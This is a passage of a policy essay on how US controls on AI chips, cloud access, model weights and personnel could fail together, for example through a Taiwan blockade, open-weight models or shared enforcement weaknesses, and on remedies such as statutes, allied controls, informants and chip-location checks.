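A quarantine could affect the chip control even if most cargo still got through. Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, says in CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025) that Beijing could justify one by alleging breaches of Chinese law, including in the making or export of chips. Chinese inspectors might then decide which chips left the island, in effect giving Beijing its own export control on the same products that BIS controls.

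CSIS considers a quarantine more likely than an invasion in the near term. The experts it surveyed in 2023 thought a violent blockade slightly more likely than an invasion within five years. Bloomberg gives both a low probability for now. In the 24 runs of a war game described in CSIS's *The First Battle of the Next War*, the defenders usually repelled an invasion, but they lost dozens of ships and Taiwan's economy was devastated. A blockade would also be risky for Beijing, since Cancian and Heginbotham conclude in *Lights Out?*, based on 26 further games, that it creates pressure to escalate and could lead to a large-scale war.

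### A blockade lasting twenty weeks

Suppose China blockades Taiwan for 20 weeks and nothing gets through. Bloomberg estimates that chip stocks elsewhere would run out within weeks. *How China Could Blockade Taiwan* (Lin, Hart and colleagues) reports that Taiwan imports about 97% of its energy and holds less than two months of coal and natural gas for power stations. In the CSIS model, the coal is gone by week nine and electricity falls to 20% of its normal level. At that point all manufacturing stops, including chip production (Defense News, 2025).

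In one severe case, a CSIS game, Taiwan's electricity supply fell to 35% of normal. American and Taiwanese convoys restored it fully within 20 weeks, but each country lost more than a hundred merchant ships.

After a blockade ends, idle factories could need months to resume exports. If they took three months, the world would lose about seven and a half months of production. CNAS estimates that the output of AI computing power more than triples each year. If that continued and older chips stayed in use, the total stock would double in about seven and a half months, so the blockade would leave the world with roughly half the AI computing power it would otherwise have had. If output were only doubling each year, the shortfall would be closer to a third.

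The states that impose the controls would suffer this loss too. BIS would have few new chips to license, and the chips already in data centres would become more valuable. The 2026 shortage, which was caused by demand rather than war, gives some idea of how much more valuable. Computing power normally gets cheaper each year, but CNAS found that renting an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2023, cost more in 2026 than it had several years earlier.

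Diversion might also increase, but that is less certain. A smuggler's profit depends on the difference between prices in China and elsewhere, and a blockade would raise both. China would lose the Nvidia chips it now buys under licence, because TSMC makes them too, but its own factories would keep running. Smugglers would also have fewer new servers to divert in transit, the method prosecutors allege in the Supermicro case. They would have to seek installed chips instead, perhaps at a cloud company short of money. A licence check at the time of sale would not catch this, so enforcement would depend more on end-use checks, for which BIS had only twelve officers stationed abroad.

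Cloud companies would have to ration capacity, as some already do. In March 2026, Anthropic tightened its usage limits for Claude at peak hours. As in any boom, refusing a doubtful customer would cost an operator little, so operators would probably apply the cloud control more strictly. But a Chinese developer that could no longer buy chips might outbid all other customers, and a small operator with heavy debts might accept its offer.

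A Taiwan crisis would affect controls on model weights mainly by keeping stolen models useful for longer. If laboratories could not get the chips to train successors, a thief would have more time to find hardware and use the model. Intelligence services would also have more reason to steal models, since theft would be one of the few ways to catch up without new chips.

A Taiwan crisis would create problems for personnel controls whether or not engineers could leave. Bloomberg expects that some engineers in Taiwan might be reluctant to work under siege. If they could leave, American chipmakers would want to hire them quickly, and hurried vetting would make it easier for spies to get in. If they could not, Beijing might later pressure them to share what they know.

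In a Taiwan crisis, the officials who run export controls would also have to write sanctions, as they did after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. This work would probably distract them less from AI than the Russia sanctions did, because advanced chips would be near the top of any sanctions list. But they could still visit data centres in Malaysia or the Gulf less often.

| Link in the scenario | Basis |
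|---|---|
| New chip supply stops for everyone | Economic model and war games |
| Existing chips gain value | Rental prices in the 2026 shortage |
| Diversion increases | Inference; the price difference could narrow |
| Cloud companies ration capacity | Documented in 2026, on a smaller scale |
| Cloud checks weaken | Inference; they could also become stricter |
| Theft of weights becomes more attractive | Inference |
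| Engineers stop work, leave or get stranded | Bloomberg's judgement on reluctance to work; otherwise inference |
| Officials turn to sanctions | Precedent from 2022 |

Whether a blockade weakens or strengthens each control matters more than the fact that it affects several at once. With the earlier illustrative figures, the stolen-weights route opens with probability 0.019 in a normal year. If a blockade doubled the failure rates of the weight, chip and cloud controls to 0.2, that probability would rise to 0.072. If it doubled only the weight control's failure rate and halved the other two to 0.05, the probability would be 0.0195, almost unchanged. A blockade is therefore a bad state of the kind calculated earlier only if it weakens the controls on computing power as well as the control on weights.

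### Why a crisis might tighten the controls

In Bloomberg's war scenario, trade between the United States and China stops completely. Officials would no longer have to judge each sale of H200s, and the bargaining that has loosened some controls would have little purpose while the fighting lasted. China would also have cut itself off from the factories that make its best imported chips. Capturing Taiwan might not restore the supply, since the fighting could damage the factories. Bloomberg suggests that if Beijing gained control of the island's chip industry, Washington might extend its export controls to Taiwan.

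Allies might join in. Bloomberg assumes they would impose tariffs on China of 25% in a blockade and 50% in a war. But Jennifer Kavanaugh, an analyst at the think tank Defense Priorities, said at the CSIS launch that a coalition against a blockade would be hard to build, because many countries would not see a longer shipping route as a threat to their existence. BIS would also be short of people to organize a coalition, because it has lost the whole office that worked with allies.

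An embargo would also be hard to enforce. Some Chinese companies that had been buying H200s lawfully would turn to smugglers. The ban might not outlast the crisis either. The CSIS war gamers want Washington to have concessions ready that would let Beijing back down without Taiwan giving up anything substantial. Relaxing chip controls would be an obvious candidate, since Washington can do it quickly and without directly harming Taiwan.

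Chip controls would probably tighten during a blockade and be most at risk afterwards, when factories are restarting, prices are high and negotiators are looking for concessions to offer. The crisis would not similarly strengthen controls on model weights, because an embargo on goods does not prevent hackers from stealing them.

### What the Iran war has tested

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran at the end of February 2026 has tested part of this scenario. It closed the Strait of Hormuz to most shipping and cut off about 30% of the world's helium supply. Chipmakers use helium to cool wafers and have no affordable substitute. Taiwan looked especially exposed. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Taiwan bought nearly 88% of its rare gas imports from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier.

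Chip production held up. In April, TSMC's finance chief said he expected no near-term effect on operations because the company had several suppliers and a safety stock (ARY News' *TSMC says war not expected to impact material supply in 'near term'* (2026)), but he warned that rising costs could reduce profits (the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Taiwan's chipmaker TSMC reports 58% jump in profit*). Ten weeks into the war, TechInsights' *The Iran War's Helium disconnect update* found no measurable effect on the industry's sales or production. By July, the United States had become the leading source of helium and similar gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, and China had temporarily banned its own exports (Wang (2026), in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*).

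The helium shortage had not ended by 18 October, according to CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think* (2026). On 15 October, TSMC had raised its forecast of revenue growth for the year to about 44%. Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) reported in November that a chemist who follows the market had heard of no chip plant closing, but that one of the three helium suppliers to Polar Semiconductor in Minnesota had restricted deliveries.

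TSMC's ability to pay explains much of this. Epoch AI estimates that electricity cost the company under 3% of its revenue in 2024, so it can pay far more for energy and gas than most other buyers. That advantage would disappear in a blockade that stopped all shipments. The Iran war therefore shows that chipmaking can survive the loss of one supplier, but it is weak evidence of whether Taiwan could survive losing all of them.

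The effect on data centres was more direct. Iran attacked Oracle and Amazon facilities in the Gulf, disrupting some services for Amazon's customers and possibly for Oracle's. Iran also threatened to destroy Stargate UAE, a very large data centre under construction for OpenAI. Missile attacks would presumably make it harder for inspectors to visit chips, and might also give owners good reasons to move them.

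The evidence that the war diverted enforcement is weak. Bloomberg reported that it had drawn top officials away from technology exports, but the report relies on unnamed sources and concerns decisions in Washington, not inspections abroad. BIS's count of end-use checks for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026 would be a better test, because it covers the first seven months of the war. A clear drop from the previous year's 1,840 checks, particularly in the Gulf and Southeast Asia, would suggest that inspectors were diverted too.

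### When a barred developer no longer needs a breach

A technical shock could make all four controls less useful even while each still works. In the test's terms, the root cause might be the publication of a powerful model. The coupling factor is that all four controls restrict access to the same thing, so a substitute for it bypasses them all. The repair test gives an odd result because the controls are not broken, and repairing them would change nothing.

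Substitutes could come from three directions, and they leave different obstacles in place.

| Substitute | What it avoids | What the developer still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, which anyone can download | Theft of weights; the cost of training | Chips to run the model |
| Distillation, or training on another model's outputs | Theft of weights; some of the need for know-how | Access to the stronger model; chips for training and use |
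| Methods that need less computing power | Part of the need to smuggle or rent chips | Know-how, and some chips |

At the end of 2026, the best open-weight models were some months behind the strongest closed models on sale, and further behind those that laboratories had not released. Most of the leading open models are Chinese, so they come partly from developers the controls are meant to hold back. The gap between open and closed models roughly limits how much a thief can gain by stealing a closed one. If open models are six months behind, stealing a new closed model gains the thief about six months. If the gap shrinks to two months, the weight control protects a third as much, even though the laboratory's security has not changed.

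The gap between open and closed models can vary by ability, and an average score across many tests could hide this. An open model may match a closed one at writing code but be far behind at planning a long project or finding flaws in software. A government worried about one dangerous ability should therefore measure the gap for that ability.

Distillation trains a weaker model on a strong model's answers to a large number of questions. It requires only one or more customer accounts, so it does not count as a failure of the weight control. A developer that wanted a million worked answers could spread the requests over a thousand accounts, each asking about 33 questions a day for a month, which is as many as an ordinary busy customer might ask.

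A student model trained by distillation usually stays somewhat behind its teacher, and its training cannot start until the teacher is available. Distillation is therefore more likely to narrow a gap than to close it. It also requires access to the teacher, so an order like the one to Anthropic in June 2026 would obstruct it. A chip shortage might also obstruct it if stricter usage limits made querying the teacher in bulk slow and expensive.

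As models take less computing to train, the chip and cloud controls in particular weaken. The H800s that DeepSeek used to train its V3 model calculate about as fast as H200s. A data centre just below the threshold in the November 2026 remote-access rule, roughly 760 H200s, could therefore repeat V3's training run in about five months, leaving aside failed attempts and earlier experiments. If better methods halved the computing required each year, two years of progress would cut this to about 38 days. V3 is no longer near the frontier, but as methods improve, a data centre below a fixed threshold can train a more capable model each year.

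The same reasoning gives an estimate of how much time the chip and cloud controls can buy. Suppose the controlling side can use *r* times as much computing power as the barred developer, and the computing needed for a given ability halves every *h* months. If both sides have the same methods, the barred developer reaches that ability later by

delay = *h* × log₂ *r*

With ten times the computing power, the delay is about 40 months if the computing power needed for a given capability halves every 12 months. If methods improve twice as fast, the delay falls to 20 months, even if no chips are smuggled. Personnel controls could preserve some of the delay by keeping the newest methods secret, but published research and open models would still spread them.

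### Why computing power would still matter

The best counterargument, from CNAS, is that total demand for computing power has not fallen as AI models have become more efficient, because companies use the savings to train larger models and serve more customers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in April 2026 that there would not be "enough compute in the world to meet the demand". He has an interest in cheaper chips and more investment, so the rise in rental prices for chips from 2023 is stronger evidence. Customers would not pay more for old hardware if efficiency had made computing power plentiful.

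A developer that downloads a capable model still needs chips to run it. Suppose one chip can run 20 AI agents at once. A developer with 1,000 chips can then run 20,000 agents, which may be enough to hack a few chosen targets. Running agents across a national economy, or using them to do a large share of AI research, might take a thousand times as many. Chip and cloud controls would therefore keep much of their value against these larger uses but lose most of it against targeted hacking.

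The severity of the technical shock depends on what the controls are for. If the aim is to keep one dangerous ability from every barred developer, a single published model can defeat it. Suppose there is a 5% chance in a given year that someone publishes a model with that ability. The chance that a barred developer obtains it is then at least 5%, however well the four controls work, which is more than twice the 1.9% for the stolen-weights route. If the aim is to limit how widely a rival can use AI, open models do much less damage, and success depends mostly on the chip and cloud controls.

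## Ways to make the controls fail separately

Once someone has published an equivalent model, no enforcement reform can restore what a control protected. Giving one of the controls its own money, law, information or staff could remedy most other shared causes of failure. Each remedy also creates a new dependence, so it is worthwhile only if the new dependence is less dangerous than the old one. The table shows the position on 4 December 2026.

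| Shared cause | Remedy | New dependence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS's budget and staffing | Protected funding; a second enforcement body | Fee income; coordination between agencies | BIS still depends on yearly budgets |
| One executive decision | Controls written into statute | Congress, which corrects mistakes slowly | Three bills due to join the annual defence bill |
| Reliance on Washington | Allied licensing and policing | Diplomatic relations | Some countries already act; one bill would press others to |
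| Vendors' records | Whistleblower rewards; outside auditors | BIS's capacity to follow up tips; whoever pays the auditor | Rewards bill through the Senate only; audits an option in the Chip Security Act |
| Too few inspectors | Chip-location checks | The manufacturer's technology | Nvidia requires them of some customers; the Chip Security Act would go further |
| Insiders | Different people approve exceptions to each control | Each company's discipline | Mostly left to companies |

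### Money and enforcement outside BIS

BIS slows down in a shutdown because Congress funds it year by year. Licence fees could keep it running. The State Department office that licenses arms exports covers much of its budget with fees, but the Export Control Reform Act forbids BIS to charge for licence applications, so Congress would have to amend the Act. At the 2025 volume of about 30,500 applications, a fee that covered BIS's whole $235 million budget would average about $7,700. BIS would then depend on the exporters it regulates, and its income would fall whenever they stopped applying.

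A simpler option would be for Congress to let the Bureau of Industry and Security carry over a reserve of about $28 million, enough to fund it for 43 days, the length of the 2025 shutdown. The reserve would not help with a chronic staff shortage or an under secretary who insists on reading every file.

A second enforcement body would help with those problems if it could work without BIS. The FBI and Homeland Security Investigations already pursue export cases, but prosecutors need BIS's engineers to establish that an item required a licence. Hiring a dozen engineers would probably make these agencies more independent than hiring a hundred agents who had to wait for BIS's specialists. The agencies would also need a rule dividing the work, or one will stand aside for the other, as Commerce reportedly did in the Megaspeed case. Such a rule could let BIS continue with blacklisting while prosecutors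 build their case.

The remedies closest to becoming law would instead give BIS more work, because it would receive both the whistleblowers' tips and the reports of failed location checks.

### Putting the rules into law

A president would find it harder to trade a control away in a negotiation if it were written into statute. Three bills would write parts of the chip and cloud controls into statute. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed them for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed to attach them to the defence bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for more than half a century, but its leaders had not yet released the text, and both chambers still had to vote.

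The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also restrict remote use of advanced chips by Chinese AI companies and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The MATCH Act covers chipmaking equipment, and the Chip Security Act covers what happens to chips after export. Nvidia lobbied successfully against a similar measure in 2025. It now says it has confidence in Congress to set limits on sales, and it supports a statutory basis for the November rule on remote access.

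BIS extended the suspension of the Affiliates Rule with four days' notice. It could not suspend an act of Congress that way, but presidents can decline to enforce a statute. In 2025 President Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement of a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban, while his officials negotiated with Beijing about its future. The proposed 30-day window may also be weaker than it sounds. If blocking a licence takes an ordinary joint resolution, the president can veto it, and Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override the veto.

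Mistakes in a statute are also harder to correct. If Congress defines the banned chips by a performance threshold and a manufacturer designs a chip just below it, an amendment might have to wait for the next defence bill, whereas BIS could correct a regulation in days. Congress could limit this problem by writing the prohibition into law and letting BIS tighten the technical threshold but not loosen it.

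The package would create a new link between controls, because the AI Overwatch Act would cover both chips and remote access. If both parts used the same definition of a Chinese company, a loophole in that definition could weaken both, as it could under the November rule. Separate definitions would reduce that risk but give exporters more paperwork.

### Allied governments

Allies can license and investigate exports under their own laws. Since September 2024, the Netherlands has licensed exports of two models of ASML chipmaking machine that the United States previously controlled. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export or tranship advanced American AI chips. Both requirements would still apply if the US Bureau of Industry and Security stopped work.

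Allies' controls are less independent of American ones if their officials wait for American information. In the Megaspeed case, Malaysia followed the American blacklisting, while Singapore's police had their own inquiry. A useful test is whether an ally has ever opened a case that Washington had not suggested, or cleared a company that Washington suspected.

The MATCH Act might make allied controls both stricter and less independent. As Faisal describes it, partner governments would have 150 days to align their rules on equipment from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and such companies would need American permission to service restricted machines in China. That would close gaps between countries' rules, but it would also move authority over some controls from The Hague and Tokyo to Washington, where one trade deal could relax them all.

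Allied controls depend on diplomatic goodwill, which a quarrel over tariffs could damage with several governments at once. They also burden firms that have done nothing wrong. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Rudometkin, whose company sells servers in Malaysia, as saying that honest customers who passed earlier checks now face "an entirely new layer of compliance". He also worries about "vilifying an entire region". If allied governments come to share his view, they will have less reason to help.

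### Informants and auditors

The alleged Supermicro scheme would have needed many people to repack servers and set out dummy servers, and any of those people could have given investigators more information than the seller's invoices did.

The Stop Stealing our Chips Act would reward and protect people who report export violations to BIS (CongressDocket, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*). The Senate passed it without opposition on 20 May 2026. Senator Mike Rounds, the sponsor, and Senator Warner welcomed the vote (Senator Warner's office, 2026). The bill's last listed action is "held at the desk", which means the House has received it but not sent it to a committee (WTFVote, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*).

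The Securities and Exchange Commission's well-established programme pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in large cases. At 10%, the $95 million settlement with Cadence would have earned an informant $9.5 million. The model works less well for smuggling, because a front company abroad may never pay its fine, and an American law against retaliation does little to protect a warehouse worker in Southeast Asia or China. A fund that paid informants even when the fine in their case went uncollected would solve the first problem.

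BIS also needs investigators to handle tips. It has about 150, so a thousand new tips a year would give each investigator nearly seven, on top of 23 cases. If BIS can't read the tips, this new source of information will fail along with everything else that depends on its staff.

Outside auditors have a different weakness, because the companies they audit usually choose and pay them. There is good evidence that this can be fixed. In an experiment on factory pollution in Gujarat, India, published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central pool and had other people recheck some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely than auditors under the usual system to falsely report that a factory met the pollution standard.

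BIS could copy the design by assigning auditors to data centres itself. It would then depend on a few firms with the right skills, some of which might also want consulting work from the cloud companies they audit. Even an honest auditor could still be fooled by dummies if told in advance which boxes to count.

### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad, to show whether anyone has diverted them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version on 26 March 2026, a week after the Supermicro indictment. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote, but Legis1 gives a count of 42–0.

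The committee's text, as Rehman quotes it, lets the commerce secretary choose the mechanism and allows a year for the first requirement, up from 180 days in the original bill. Commerce would have two years from enactment to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them, so those might not arrive until the end of 2030. Companies would also have to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of barred countries, or when there is evidence of tampering.

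Industry disagrees about whether location checks are practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America reported that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's technical staff told him privately, but never in writing, that they could of course do it. Nvidia's later conduct supports Foster. On 30 November the company announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out its chips to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying chip locations. Tom's Hardware noted that the tool had previously been optional.

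Fleet Intelligence estimates location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes, and produces records that BIS can audit. It covers more than 100,000 chips, fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone reportedly bought. Nvidia's developer page lists attestation, the signed proof of a chip's identity, for the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not for Hopper, which includes the H100 and H200. For Hopper chips, an inspector would be less sure that a reply came from the right chip.

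Even where attestation works, it runs through Nvidia's own verification service, so one stolen key could still defeat several controls. Other suppliers of location technology include GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, three American security firms that support the bill and acknowledge that they would benefit from it, according to Sputnik (2026), a Russian state news agency relaying an NBC report. An outside firm could run the servers that measure the delays, which would remove one dependence on Nvidia, but proof of the chip's identity would still come from a key that the manufacturer put in it.

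Location checks would reduce the need for inspectors only if false alarms were rare. If a million covered chips were abroad and 1% failed a check each year for innocent reasons, BIS could receive 10,000 false reports a year, more than five times the number of end-use checks it made in fiscal 2025. However, one visit could settle many reports from the same building.

The checks would be most useful in a Taiwan crisis, when smugglers would turn to chips already installed. BIS would need a record, made before the crisis, of where those chips were. The committee's text lets Commerce keep such a record but doesn't require it.

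Successful location checks could also tempt the government to remove other checks. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) argues that chip security mechanisms could allow more flexible export controls and larger shipments to partner countries. Suppose smugglers attempt 100 diversions a year, licence reviews stop half, and location checks catch 90% of the rest, so five succeed. If the government then drops the reviews, ten succeed, even though location checks still catch 90% of attempts. If shipments and attempts also double, 20 succeed.

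### Programs that failed on the same inputs

Controls with separate staff, budgets and laws can still fail together. Knight and Leveson found in 1986 that this can happen with separately written software. Students at two American universities, without working together, wrote 27 programs from one specification for deciding from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Every program passed 200 acceptance tests before the researchers ran it on a million random inputs.

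Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently at their measured rates. On two inputs, eight failed at once. The programmers had not copied one another. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* explains the result by saying that people with similar training make similar mistakes in the same hard places.

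Two preprints from 2026 repeated the experiment with coding agents and still found substantial joint failure, according to *Builder, Defender, Breaker*. The article also cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine leading models. At least 62% of the programs had security flaws, and the models made broadly the same errors. A data centre and a regulator that each buy a different AI tool for screening customers may therefore overlook the same front company.

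The mathematics applies to human checks too. The chance that two checks both miss a case is

miss rate of the first × miss rate of the second + covariance

The covariance measures how far the two miss rates rise and fall together from case to case. Suppose BIS and an allied government each miss 20% of front companies. If all front companies were equally hard to spot and the two made their mistakes independently, 4% would get past both. Now suppose one front company in five is disguised so well that each misses it 80% of the time, while each misses the others 5% of the time. Each still misses 20% overall, but even if their mistakes are independent within each group, 13% get past both. That is over three times as many, although the two share no staff, data or law.

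Adding a third government that checks the same company registers would do little to catch well-made front companies. A different kind of evidence, such as electricity use, satellite images or an informant, might help more. The article cites earlier theoretical work by Littlewood and Miller showing that deliberately different methods can fail together even less often than independent ones, because one is strong where the other is weak.

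### More guards, or better-placed ones

*The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004) warned against the rush to add security forces at American nuclear sites after the September 2001 attacks. Its argument is about people who know of each other. A new guard may be a terrorist's accomplice and could defeat the other guards too. Guards may shirk because they expect colleagues to do the work. Managers who feel well protected may also take risks they would otherwise avoid.

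Each of these problems has a counterpart in the controls on AI. A larger BIS has more people a smuggler could bribe, a data centre may skip a check because it assumes the exporter made it, and officials may approve more sales because they trust the location data.

Matthew Bunn, a nuclear-security specialist, accepted the warning but not the conclusion people might draw from it. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn 2004), he points out that the results depend heavily on how much each guard is assumed to shirk, about which no public data existed. In Sagan's model, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn tried multiplying it by 0.85 or 0.95 instead. The table gives the chance that at least one guard does the job.

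| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, adding a third guard does slight harm, and six guards are useless. Under a milder assumption, adding more guards keeps helping. Bunn thinks this milder assumption, multiplication, is more plausible because many sites employ large guard forces, and their managers evidently do not believe that a handful of guards is worthless.

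Extra people can also strengthen a defence in ways Sagan's model leaves out. A two-person rule needs enough staff to run it, and a single traitor matters less among 20 guards than among five. Guards who expect to win are also less likely to run away.

Bunn also warns that hurried hiring can mean weaker background checks and less training, and he cites some evidence of both at American nuclear plants after 2001. BIS should take this seriously if Congress grants its request to more than double its enforcement staff, because a few hundred agents hired in one year could include the kind of insiders the agency is supposed to catch.

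Bunn mainly recommends running tests rather than arguing from first principles. American nuclear sites must face mock attacks by a force of specified size and skill, and he wants people other than the guards to design the exercises. A similar test for export controls would specify an opponent, such as a company with $50 million and a clean Singapore address that wants 800 chips, and record which sellers, data centres and licensing officers stop it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes a measure of correlated failure that would suit the results. It divides the observed rate of joint misses by the rate expected if the checks were independent. In the example of the two governments, it is 13% divided by 4%, or about 3.3. A result near 1 would support a claim that two checks are independent.

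### Better controls or more separate ones?

Suppose a government can afford to halve either every control's failure rate or the beta factor, which is the share of each control's failures that come from a cause affecting all the controls. Each control starts with a failure rate of 0.1 a year and a beta factor of 0.1. These inputs are illustrative.

| | All four controls fail | Stolen-weights route opens | Chip or cloud control fails |
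|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.01% | 2.5% | 18.0% |
| Halve every failure rate, shared cause included | 0.50% | 0.9% | 9.3% |
| Halve only the separate failures | 1.00% | 1.4% | 9.7% |
| Halve the beta factor | 0.51% | 2.2% | 18.5% |

Halving every failure rate looks best only if the improvements also halve the shared cause. Better locks and better-trained inspectors do not make a shared cause such as a trade deal half as likely. If they reduce only separate failures, the chance that all four controls fail hardly changes, whereas halving the beta factor cuts that chance by about half.

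On the stolen-weights route, ordinary improvements that halve the separate failures still help more at these values. They lower the probability that the route opens to 1.4%, while halving the beta factor lowers it to 2.2%. Separate failures matter more on this route because it does not require all four controls to fail. (The 2.2% assumes that the shared failures removed by halving the beta factor become separate ones. If they disappeared instead, the figure would be 2.0%.) Once the beta factor exceeds about 0.24, halving it helps more than halving the separate failures. At 0.5, which is conceivable for controls that one government can suspend, the route opens with probability 5.5%. Halving the separate failures lowers that only to 5.1%, while halving the beta factor lowers it to 3.6%.

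For the chip and cloud controls alone, making them fail separately slightly raises the chance of a leak. A government that mainly wants to stop chip smuggling and the renting of cloud computing should therefore spend on better checks first.

### A checklist for a proposed control

Anyone judging a proposed control can ask the questions below about both that control and the one it is supposed to back up. Any answer the two share is a possible coupling factor, and the proposal should explain what would stop a failure from spreading through it. The right-hand column gives answers for Fleet Intelligence as of early December 2026.

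| | Question | Fleet Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Who does the daily work, and could they continue if BIS closed for six weeks? | Nvidia and the cloud company could; BIS's audits would probably stop |
| Money | Who pays, and does the payer lose income by refusing a customer? | Nvidia, which offers the tool free and earns its money from selling chips |
| Law | Who can suspend the requirement, and how quickly? | Nvidia, at any time, until a law requires location checks |
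| Data | Who supplies the first information, and can anyone check it against another source? | The customer's servers; site visits by Nvidia or BIS |
| Keys | Whose signing keys and login system does it trust? | Nvidia's |
| People | Which individuals could defeat it alone, and what else can they open? | Potentially, staff who run Nvidia's verification service; their other access is not public |
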